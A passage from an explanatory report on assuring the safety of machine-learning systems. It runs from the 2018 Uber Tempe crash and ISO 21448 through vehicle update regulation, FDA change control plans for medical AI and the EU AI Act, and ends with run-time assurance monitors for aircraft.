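| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stays still |
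| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
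| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Earlier positions could correct these assumptions, because two of them are enough to estimate a speed:

v = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁).

But whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. With only one position, the software could not calculate a speed, so it predicted that the object would stay still.

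At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, Herzberg would have moved about 3.6 metres, roughly the width of a lane, between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact. Software that kept all her past positions could have detected this steady sideways movement however it classified her. Uber's software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk.

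### A second without braking

The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard, or until the operator took over, and it did not warn the operator that the delay had begun. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. Borg and colleagues rated this problem, known as ghost braking, as the worse hazard for SMIRK.

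After the delay, the car would brake if the permitted braking could still prevent a crash. Otherwise the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the collision. The operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from her when the delay began. The distance a car needs to stop is

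d = v² / 2a,

where v is its speed and a its deceleration. From 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s), braking at 7 m/s² takes about 27 metres. Police calculated that the car could manage 0.92 g (9 m/s²) on that road, which takes about 21 metres. Full braking at that moment would therefore have stopped the car just short of her or, allowing for the time brakes take to respond, hit her at a much lower speed. Uber's limits ruled this out even without the delay. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. By the same arithmetic, braking immediately within the limits would have cut the impact speed only to about 35 mph.

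The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake controller could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With Volvo's braking active, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

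### The operator

A camera inside the car showed the operator looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

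The NTSB also listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency as contributing causes. Automation complacency is people's tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Uber put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars.

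### A crash without a fault

The car's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. ISO 21448 describes two sources of functional insufficiency, and the Tempe crash involved both. One is a gap in the specification, such as Uber's failure to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The other is a limit on a component's performance, such as the classifier's inability to settle on one class for a person with a bicycle.

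ISO 26262 leaves both to ISO 21448, and BSI, the British standards body, describes the same division. The boundary is less clear for the discarded positions, since an engineer could reasonably call discarding them a design mistake. But the software did what its designers intended, so it would have passed tests against its own requirements.

Uber could not have followed ISO 21448 in 2018, because the first version appeared in 2019 and the full standard in June 2022. The standard also covers only cars in series production, so it would not strictly have applied to a prototype.

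### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency does no harm until something in the surroundings, called a triggering condition, exposes it. ASAM, which sets standards for vehicle testing, explains in *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* that a triggering condition sets off a system reaction that may lead to a hazardous event. In Tempe, the triggering condition was a person walking a bicycle across the lanes at night.

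ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developer | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown to the developer | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers try to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. When they know a scenario is hazardous, they can redesign the system, restrict where it operates or hand control to a person, and then test the scenario again. They cannot test a scenario nobody has thought of, so they have to search for unknown hazards and argue that those remaining are rare enough.

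Under ISO 21448, the developer sets acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, for example that the car should cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers do. Test mileage alone can rarely show that a car meets such a criterion. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the death rate is below about 3/n. Uber's cars had covered the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. Even if the software had driven every mile, that record could only have shown a rate below one death per 187,000 miles. The US average for all driving was then roughly one per 90 million miles, and showing that the cars matched it would have taken about 270 million miles without a death.

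False alarms need a limit as well. An annex to ISO (2019), the standard's first version, gives a worked example of an acceptable false-alarm rate for emergency braking. Uber limited false alarms by delaying braking, which also delayed it when the danger was real.

The standard's advice on machine learning is in an informative annex, so developers don't have to follow it. The annex treats training as a possible source of insufficiencies, for instance when the training data leave out some kinds of road user. ISO/PAS 8800 has since developed this advice much further.

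### What the steps would have caught

Applied to the Tempe prototype, the main steps of ISO 21448 could have revealed the following:

| Step | What it could have revealed | Does someone have to imagine the scenario? |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the function and its operating conditions | People cross away from crosswalks on these streets | No, operators met them routinely |
| Identify hazards | The car does not brake for a person | No |
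| Analyse the planning software | A change of class erases an object's earlier positions | No |
| Look for triggering conditions in what the sensors detect | A person pushing a bicycle keeps changing class | Yes |
| Consider foreseeable misuse | The operator looks at a phone | No, Uber had already caught 18 operators |
| Test known scenarios | The car fails to stop for a dummy crossing with a bicycle | Yes, someone has to put it on the list |
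| Search for unknown scenarios | Recorded drives contain objects whose class keeps changing | No, if engineers search for the pattern |

Analysis of the planning software was the best chance to prevent the crash. An engineer who asked what happened to a prediction when an object changed class would have found the fault without thinking of bicycles. The remedy would also have worked for any other object that the classifier labeled inconsistently.

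Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that played jaywalking pedestrians. Its software was not designed to account for jaywalkers, so Uber relied on the operators to respond to them. It had also disciplined or dismissed 18 operators who broke its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, but still had only one person in each car.

The four areas in ISO 21448 are less precise than they look, because whether a scenario is "known" depends on how much detail someone uses to describe it. Uber knew that people cross between junctions, but it had apparently not considered a person whom the software reclassified several times in three seconds. A team could test with an ordinary pedestrian, record the scenario as safe and leave the dangerous variant untested.

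### How a fleet learns

ISO 21448 also covers the period after release, when cars meet scenarios their developers did not know about. *What Is ISO 21448?*, an introduction by the software-testing company Validas, explains that developers then have to update the cars to handle the new scenario. For a car with trained networks, this starts with events the cars record, such as sudden braking, an operator taking over or an object whose classification keeps changing. Engineers work out what triggered each event and add the scenario to their list of known hazards. They then retrain the network offline on similar recordings from the whole fleet, and test and release the new version much as an aircraft maker would update a landing system.

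Between releases, every car runs the same frozen model, so the fleet as a whole learns but no single car does.

This arrangement also finds rare events sooner than a single car learning on its own could. Suppose a dangerous scenario occurs once in 10 million miles. A car that drives 50,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 200 years, but a fleet that drives two million miles a week would meet it about every five weeks.

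Uber's work after the crash followed much of the same pattern, although it mainly changed the design, not the trained weights. The new software kept an object's past positions when its class changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also removed the one-second delay, raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, to 20 m/s³, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the September 2018 software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the time of the original impact. That is encouraging, but Uber's engineers knew which crash they had to prevent. When testing resumed that December, Uber limited it to a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, with two people in each car.

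### Waymo and the school buses

Because US car makers certify their own vehicles, their regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), relies mainly on recalls, which manufacturers can often carry out by sending new software. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, did this in late 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms in Atlanta and Austin. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query...*, Waymo reported no collisions. It finished installing the corrected software on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December.

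On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. It said most of the reported incidents had happened after the date of the fix. The new software may still have been better than the old, because almost a year had passed since the fix and Waymo may have driven more miles in that time than before. But if the reports are right, the fix was incomplete, and Waymo's tests had not shown this before release.

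A developer can also respond by narrowing the operational design domain. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. The company tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day, then recalled 3,791 cars (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, 2026). In June it recalled 3,871 cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones, after at least 13 incidents, and kept them off freeways while it worked on a fix (Motor1, *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, 2026). It issued another recall in November, after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes, and was again keeping its cars off freeways because it had no final remedy (Hale, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026). Such restrictions work quickly and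 need no retraining, but the company loses business.

### The law on updates

Many countries, including Japan and the members of the EU, use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle design before the manufacturer sells it. An update can change the car that the authority approved, and a United Nations regulation in force since January 2021 deals with this problem. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN commission that hosts the negotiations on vehicle rules, a manufacturer needs a certified system for managing updates. For each update, it has to record:

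- the purpose, and which vehicle functions may be affected
- whether the update affects anything that an authority has approved, and whether the manufacturer sought a new approval
- how the car can install the update safely and securely
- confirmation that the update passed verification and validation.

The manufacturer must also check whether the earlier test results still cover the car. If they do not, it may need an extended approval before releasing the update.

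Regulation 156 does not mention learning in the car, but the officials and companies who work on the UN rules have interpreted it as ruling this out. At a 2022 meeting on *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper from FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, the car makers' representative agreed that a new version of AI software that affects type approval needs approval before release. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that AI updates should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. A more recent UN working document, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes regulated safety systems as not learning in the field. It treats a retrained model as a new version that needs fresh validation and a controlled release under Regulation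 156.

In June 2026 the UN vehicle forum approved a separate UN regulation for cars that drive themselves. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but the formal notice to the countries concerned, dated 30 July, gives them six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The draft, numbered 185, will then become law unless more than a fifth of them object, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026.

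The new regulation requires a manufacturer to show that its system drives at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system, present a safety case, record safety data in the car and report on performance after release. According to the session reports published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the regulation relies more on these measures than on tests with a pass mark. This suits the fleet-learning loop, because monitoring after release is part of the evidence.

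China has put tighter limits on software updates. In February 2025, its industry ministry and market regulator told car makers to file updates with the authorities before release and to get permission before changing a car's approved technical parameters. An update that removes a safety defect counts as a recall. In April, the industry ministry added that companies could not use remote updates to test and improve driver-assistance features on customers' cars without approval. China's national standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

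### Frequent releases and revalidation

One objection to fleet learning is that developers may release new versions faster than they can gather evidence for them. Suppose one version wrongly passes a stopped school bus once in every 1,000 encounters. To show with 95% confidence that the next version does so less often, its developer needs about 3,000 encounters without an error. If the developer then retrains the network to fix a problem with construction zones, the weights change and, strictly speaking, the count for school buses starts over. A company that releases a version every two weeks would have to repeat this work each time for every hazard on its list.

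Developers reply that they can test a new version without waiting for new encounters on the road. They can rerun thousands of recorded encounters in simulation within hours, compare the old and new versions case by case, and release the new one to a few cars first. They also point out that delaying a release leaves a known fault in every car.

The reply is convincing for faults that developers have already recorded. It is weaker for faults that a new version introduces, because the stored scenarios are all known. Recordings also become less reliable when the new version drives differently, because other road users would have reacted differently to it. The school-bus recall suggests that a fix can fall short even for a hazard the developer knew about.

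Governments have started to discuss how much approval each update should need. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 that authorities approve a manufacturer's system for managing data, training and changes, so that each model update would not need a new approval. US medical device regulators have a more specific alternative, which is to approve a plan for particular changes in advance.

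At a meeting the same month, Japan warned that the decisions of end-to-end driving systems are hard to inspect and reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Regulation 156 also suits such systems poorly because it requires manufacturers to state which functions an update may affect. If one network does all the driving, the safe answer after retraining is to list every driving function, even if the update was meant to fix a small fault.

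## Approving a model's changes in advance: the US route for medical devices

A frozen model stays the same while the hospital around it changes. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* distinguishes two ways this makes a model less accurate. Dataset drift means the inputs change, for example because a laboratory buys new instruments that give slightly different readings. Concept drift means the link between inputs and outcomes changes, for example because doctors adopt a new treatment and fewer patients with the same readings die.

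### What ageing costs a frozen model

In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers in Hong Kong used intensive care records from public hospitals to train models to predict which patients would die. They trained the same kind of model separately on each year from 2008 to 2017, then tested all ten versions on patients from 2018. They scored each version by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

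| Training year | AUROC on 2018 patients | Pairs ranked the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.8516 | 14.8% |
| 2013 | 0.8809 | 11.9% |
| 2017 | 0.8783 | 12.2% |

The ten-year-old model ranked about a fifth more pairs wrongly than the one-year-old model. That is a modest loss for a decade, and the model trained on 2013 data did slightly better than the newest one. However, the study was retrospective, and nobody used these models to treat patients. The AUROC also measures only ranking, so if treatment improves and deaths fall by a third, a model can still score well while overstating everyone's risk.

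Other frozen models also get worse over time. Vela and colleagues tested 128 combinations of model and data set from several fields and found a decline in 91% of them, according to *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for examining tissue samples. The review warns against treating the 91% as the share of medical products that will get worse, and against retraining whenever accuracy drops. For example, if a technician has set up a new scanner wrongly, the remedy is to correct the setup.

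In the United States, a manufacturer that retrains a diagnostic model often needs to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because the agency generally requires one for changes that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness.

### From locked algorithms to a plan for change

Companies have sold AI-enabled medical devices in the United States since 1995, according to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the number of FDA-authorised devices of this kind grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025. These devices reach the market by three routes. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval. Most others go through 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already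 on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route.

The early approvals were for frozen models, which the FDA calls "locked". In a discussion paper of April 2019, the agency defined a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. Engineers use the word "determinism" for both of these properties, among others. The FDA contrasted locked algorithms with adaptive ones, which change their behaviour as they learn from new data, and proposed reviewing a manufacturer's intended changes along with the original device.

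Congress wrote advance approval of changes into law on 29 December 2022. Section 515C of the main US law on food, drugs and devices lets a manufacturer change a device without a new submission if the change is consistent with a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes future changes to the model, and the FDA approves it together with the device. The device must keep its intended use. The FDA can also require performance standards for the changes and a warning to users if the device stops working as intended.

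The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and a final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which took effect in December 2024. The current edition, dated August 2025, recommends the same three-part plan. These recommendations are not binding, although the law behind them is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

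### The parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each intended change, the reason for it, and the performance the changed device should reach. In the 2024 edition, the FDA recommends keeping the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same type, accepting images from new makes of scanner, and improving results for a group of patients the device already covers.

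The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It has four components:

- data management: how the manufacturer will collect and label new data, and keep the test data away from training
- retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what triggers a new round of training
- performance evaluation: the tests, the statistics and the pass marks
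- update procedures: how the new version reaches users, what they are told and how the manufacturer monitors it.

A table links every planned change to the methods that will support it. This provides traceability from each change to its tests, but doesn't cover individual weights. The manufacturer must also commit to recording any failed evaluation and not releasing that change, unless the cause turns out to be unrelated to the plan.

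In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together, because individually harmless changes can interact. For example, retraining a model to catch more cases might slightly increase false alarms, and accepting images from older scanners might increase them further.

The FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices:

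| Device | Change allowed under its plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Retraining to cut false alarms while still detecting nearly as many emergencies | Claiming to predict an emergency before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | Running on more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Using a heat-sensing camera, or giving the software to patients |
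| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for one group of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| Feeding tube checker | Finding more misplaced tubes, and working with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs in the same X-rays |

The ventilator case is the strictest because the FDA had approved the change and the manufacturer departed only from the agreed method of checking it. In the feeding tube case, the new function was as accurate as the old one, but that did not help the manufacturer because its plan did not mention collapsed lungs.

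A device changed outside its plan generally counts as "adulterated" and "misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell and lets the FDA seek its seizure or a court order. The plan also depends on the manufacturer's quality system, the procedures it uses to control design and production. For the highest-risk devices, the FDA must refuse a plan if that system does not meet the rules.

### Fibresolve, version 1 to version 2

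Fibresolve, from the Californian company IMVARIA, analyses CT scans of the chest to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. More than 200 other lung diseases can look similar, and the surgical biopsy that settles difficult cases is risky. The FDA authorised the software in 2024 through the De Novo route, with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update under that plan. The research team includes IMVARIA staff, so the company was reporting on its own product.

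Version 1 used only the scan. The update made one planned change, adding a second network that uses the scan along with the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). Version 2 combines the outputs of both networks. If the breathing measurement is missing, the software uses version 1.

The plan set these limits:

- Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the software identifies, had to be above 30%.
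- Specificity, the share of patients without it whom the software correctly clears, had to be above 80%.
- Neither figure could be more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1's.
- No patient could appear in both the training data and the test data.

The first two limits were the ones version 1 had met. The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients from two US hospitals, whose data it had kept out of training. Surgical tissue supported the diagnosis in 95% of cases.

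| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease identified, of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it cleared, of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

Version 2 passed, although its improvement could be due to chance. Allowing for sampling error, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 1.2 percentage points lower to 9.1 points higher than version 1's. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and version 2 got six more right overall, so it must have corrected eight errors and introduced two.

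The company could release version 2 without a new submission. Under the FDA's rules, it would need one for a version that detects a different lung disease, because that would change the intended use. It would also need one for any significant change outside the plan, or for a planned change that it tested differently from how the plan specified.

The 300 test patients came from registries and trials that collected data between 2005 and 2018. The result therefore shows that version 2 is no worse on patients from those years, but not whether drift has made either version less accurate on today's scanners and patients. The same 300 people had already been used to test version 1, and repeated use makes any test set less informative. The FDA recommends that a plan explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data.

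### Automatic and site-specific updates

The FDA's guidance covers both manual updates, which a person reviews, and automatic updates, which the software installs by itself. The FDA calls automatic updates "continuous learning". It "will consider" plans for them, but says they add complexity and suggests that manufacturers set limits on how far such updates can go and discuss them with the agency first.

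A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals. The manufacturer must then state which local conditions justify a separate version and tell users which one they have. In the ventilator example, only the sites with the relevant patients received the retrained model. Local versions can suit local patients better, but there is less data on each, so a rare fault takes longer to show up.

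Manufacturers may apply for approval of devices that learn in use, but no device that retrains a large neural network in use appears to have won FDA authorisation by early December 2026. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, described the AI devices then on the US market as locked. Devices that tailor treatment to one patient come closest to learning in use. The iLet insulin pump, which the FDA cleared in 2023, starts from the patient's body weight and keeps adjusting its doses in response to glucose readings. Like the F-15's controller, it adapts according to a fixed rule that its designers wrote.

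### How many devices have a plan

Most AI-enabled devices are still authorised without a predetermined change control plan. Of the 168 that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Of those 28, 15 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology, and 17 came from US manufacturers.

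*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a later count of devices from 2023 to 2025 by Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues. They also found that most manufacturers did not use plans, and called this a "missed opportunity". One likely reason is that a manufacturer has to know its next few changes, and how it will test them, before the first version is on sale. A small company whose product is still evolving may find it easier to submit again later.

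### The AI Act's rule for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act deals with learning in use more directly. Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs. For example, if a hospital scans only patients whom a model marks as high risk, its records will contain no scans of the sick patients the model marked as low risk. Retraining on those records would reinforce the model's mistake.

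Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the EU's check that a product meets the law, after any substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the developer determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This resembles the American plan, but a developer can rely on the EU provision for learning in use without asking for special consideration. The Act has no equivalent of the FDA's detailed protocol, so the content of an acceptable plan will depend on standards and on the bodies that carry out the assessments.

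Medical devices sold in Europe must also satisfy the EU's separate medical device regulation. Under that regulation, a change that could affect safety or performance may need new approval from the body that certified the device, even if the change satisfies Article 43(4).

None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that also amended the EU's aviation rules, postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national arrangements were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

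| High-risk systems | New date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment or education | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The earlier dates were August 2026 for the first group and August 2027 for the second. While the delay was still a proposal, the European Commission explained in slides published as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) that no system counts as high-risk until the chapter defining the term applies. So until August 2028, Article 15(4) does not bind manufacturers of learning medical devices, and they cannot rely on Article 43(4).

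### Weak public evidence, and decline within the limits

Critics object that outsiders can rarely check a plan. Only 77 of the 168 public summaries from 2024 (45.8%) gave any information on the sex, race or ethnicity of the patients in the data, and 26 covered race or ethnicity. Without this information, doctors cannot tell whether a model, or a later update, was tested on people like their patients. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the tests and the pass marks, but lets manufacturers withhold trade secrets. IMVARIA, for example, keeps the full design and training procedure of Fibresolve secret.

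The FDA defends this approach on the grounds that it sees the whole plan before approving it and that the manufacturer must keep test records for every change. Those records protect patients only if inspectors look at them. When a manufacturer later makes a new submission, the FDA wants a summary of the changes so far but does not intend to review again whether each was adequate. A competitor that wants to show equivalence through the 510(k) route must by law compare its device with the version the FDA reviewed, not one updated under a plan, which stops unreviewed changes from spreading through that route.

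A second objection is that a device can get worse while staying within its limits. Version 1 of Fibresolve had a sensitivity of 41%. With a very large test set, a new version with a sensitivity of 32% could pass both the 30% minimum and the 10-point margin, though it would miss more than a fifth of the patients version 1 finds. With only 83 patients, the effective minimum is higher, because a new version has to exceed 30% by more than chance would explain. By a standard statistical test at the 5% level, it would have to identify at least 33 of the 83, one fewer than version 1 did.

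Small declines in performance could also add up over several updates. If a manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, five updates could each lose two points and still pass, for a total loss of ten points. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor, which limits the total loss on the test data.

Neither comparison reveals a decline in the model's performance in the hospital, where patients may no longer resemble those in the test data. *Validation is not enough* (2026) criticises the assumption that a single validation shows a model will stay reliable after deployment. The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance after each update, and suggests that they consider criteria for going back to an earlier version. It leaves the details to each plan. More advice may follow, since the FDA intends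 to finalise its draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life.

Monitoring data can also mislead a manufacturer that uses it to retrain a model. If doctors act on the model's warning and save the patient, the record shows a warning followed by survival, which looks like a false alarm. Retraining on such records may teach the model to stop giving useful warnings.

### What aircraft would need

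An aviation authority could approve a similar plan. For a landing system like Daedalean's, the plan might permit retraining on pictures of more runways within the same operational design domain, with fixed tests and pass marks. It would classify such updates in advance as minor or major, and authorised European manufacturers could approve the minor ones themselves, as they already do for other minor design changes.

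The pass marks would have to be much tighter, which makes the tests much larger. Suppose a new version is exactly as good as the old one, but on a share d of cases one version is right and the other wrong. To show that the new version is not worse by a margin m, the manufacturer needs about

n ≈ 6.2 · d / m²

independent cases. This allows a 5% chance of passing a version that is worse by the full margin and a 20% chance of failing one that is just as good. If the versions differ in this way on 5% of cases, a 10-point margin like Fibresolve's takes only about 31 cases, and a one-point margin takes 3,100. A margin of one in 100,000 takes 3.1 billion, or about 16 years of continuous filming at six pictures a second. Even if the versions differed on only 0.5% of pictures, the test would take 310 million.

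An aircraft manufacturer would therefore have to set pass marks for the whole landing system, not the network alone, and rerun the tests after each update. It would also need separate limits for each part of the operational design domain, so that gains at 200 airports could not hide a failure at one.

A bad update could also do more harm in an aircraft. A doctor can compare Fibresolve's answer with other evidence before acting, and an error affects one patient at a time. An aircraft may have only seconds to recover, with everyone on board at risk. A faulty version would also reach the whole fleet, and duplicate computers on one aircraft would give no protection if they ran the same network. An aviation plan would need a staged release, in which a few aircraft run the new version without acting on its output, and a tested way to return to the old version. Fibresolve's fallback to version 1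 is a simple precedent for such a return.

Outcomes are also harder to learn from in aviation. A hospital can eventually find out from follow-up or a biopsy whether a diagnosis was right, but a safe landing does not show whether the guidance was accurate, because the pilot may have corrected for its errors.

Functions with a known correct answer would be the easiest to start with. For Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser, a plan could allow any retrained version that stays within a fixed distance of the algorithm the adviser replaced. For the collision-avoidance networks with safety nets, a plan could require the manufacturer to rebuild the net after each retraining and check every grid point again, with no mismatches allowed. That test needs no statistical margin, but EASA's limits on criticality would still exclude the function.

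## A verified monitor around an unverified controller: run-time assurance

Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer still has to gather evidence about every new version of a model. Run-time assurance moves that work to other parts of the system. A verified monitor watches an unverified component while it operates, and hands control to a verified backup when the aircraft nears a safety limit. If the monitor and backup can cope with anything the component does, the safety argument depends much less on the component's behaviour. Some engineers conclude that a manufacturer could then change the component freely, or even let it learn in service.

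### From Simplex to an industry standard

Run-time assurance began with the Simplex architecture, which Seto and three colleagues proposed in 1998 for upgrading control software safely while it ran, according to the history in Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues' *ASTM F3269*. A complex controller runs the system because it performs better, and a simple one that engineers can verify takes over if the complex one misbehaves.

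The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system works this way, with the pilot as the unverified controller. It takes control when a crash is imminent, flies a recovery manoeuvre, and returns control once the flight path is clear of the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that the system contains no machine learning. It also waits until after a human pilot would have acted, so that it rarely interferes with a mission.

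ASTM, a US standards body, turned the idea into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269, in 2017. The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It describes five parts:

- The complex function is the unverified component. It can be a neural network, commercial software without development records, or a person.
- The input manager checks incoming data, for example by rejecting a compass heading outside 0 to 360 degrees.
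- The safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, the complex function's output or both with a trigger threshold.
- The switch passes on commands from one source at a time.
- The recovery function is the backup, which has to keep the aircraft within its limits.

Developers must build the last four parts to the assurance level that the safety assessment requires. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if the complex function performs a Level A task, the parts around it also need Level A assurance.

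The designer sets two boundaries. Crossing the outer one means that the whole arrangement has failed. The inner one is the trigger threshold, and the space between them gives the backup room to work. The designer also has to determine the system's coverage, which is the set of conditions where at least one monitor can detect a problem and at least one backup can deal with it:

D = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …).

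Each R is the set of conditions that one backup can handle, and each M is the set that one monitor can judge. For example, the R of a backup that stops the aircraft includes no conditions after take-off. The standard forbids operation outside D.

### How early the monitor has to act

Suppose an aircraft taxis at speed v with its nose pointing at an angle θ away from the centreline, and the backup brakes to a halt. Let t be the delay before the brakes take effect, including both detection and switching, and let a be the deceleration. Before it stops, the aircraft covers a distance of

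s = vt + v²/2a,

and drifts s·sin θ sideways. If it has to stay within Y metres of the centreline, and the monitor's estimate of its position may be wrong by e metres, the monitor must act by the time the aircraft is

y = Y − s·sin θ − e

metres from the centreline.

Suppose the limit is 10 metres, the angle is 10 degrees, the deceleration is 2 m/s² and, for now, the position estimate is perfect. An automatic monitor might need half a second to detect the drift and another half-second to switch and apply the brakes. A pilot might need three seconds in total.

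| Taxi speed | Distance to stop, automatic monitor | Sideways drift | Latest trigger point, automatic monitor | Latest trigger point, pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (10 knots) | 11 m | 2.0 m | 8.0 m | 6.3 m |
| 10 m/s (19 knots) | 35 m | 6.1 m | 3.9 m | 0.4 m |
| 15 m/s (29 knots) | 71 m | 12.4 m | None | None |

At 15 m/s, the aircraft would cross the limit even if the monitor acted while the aircraft was still on the centreline. The monitor would have to act on the angle before it reached about 8 degrees, or the designer would have to lower the permitted speed.

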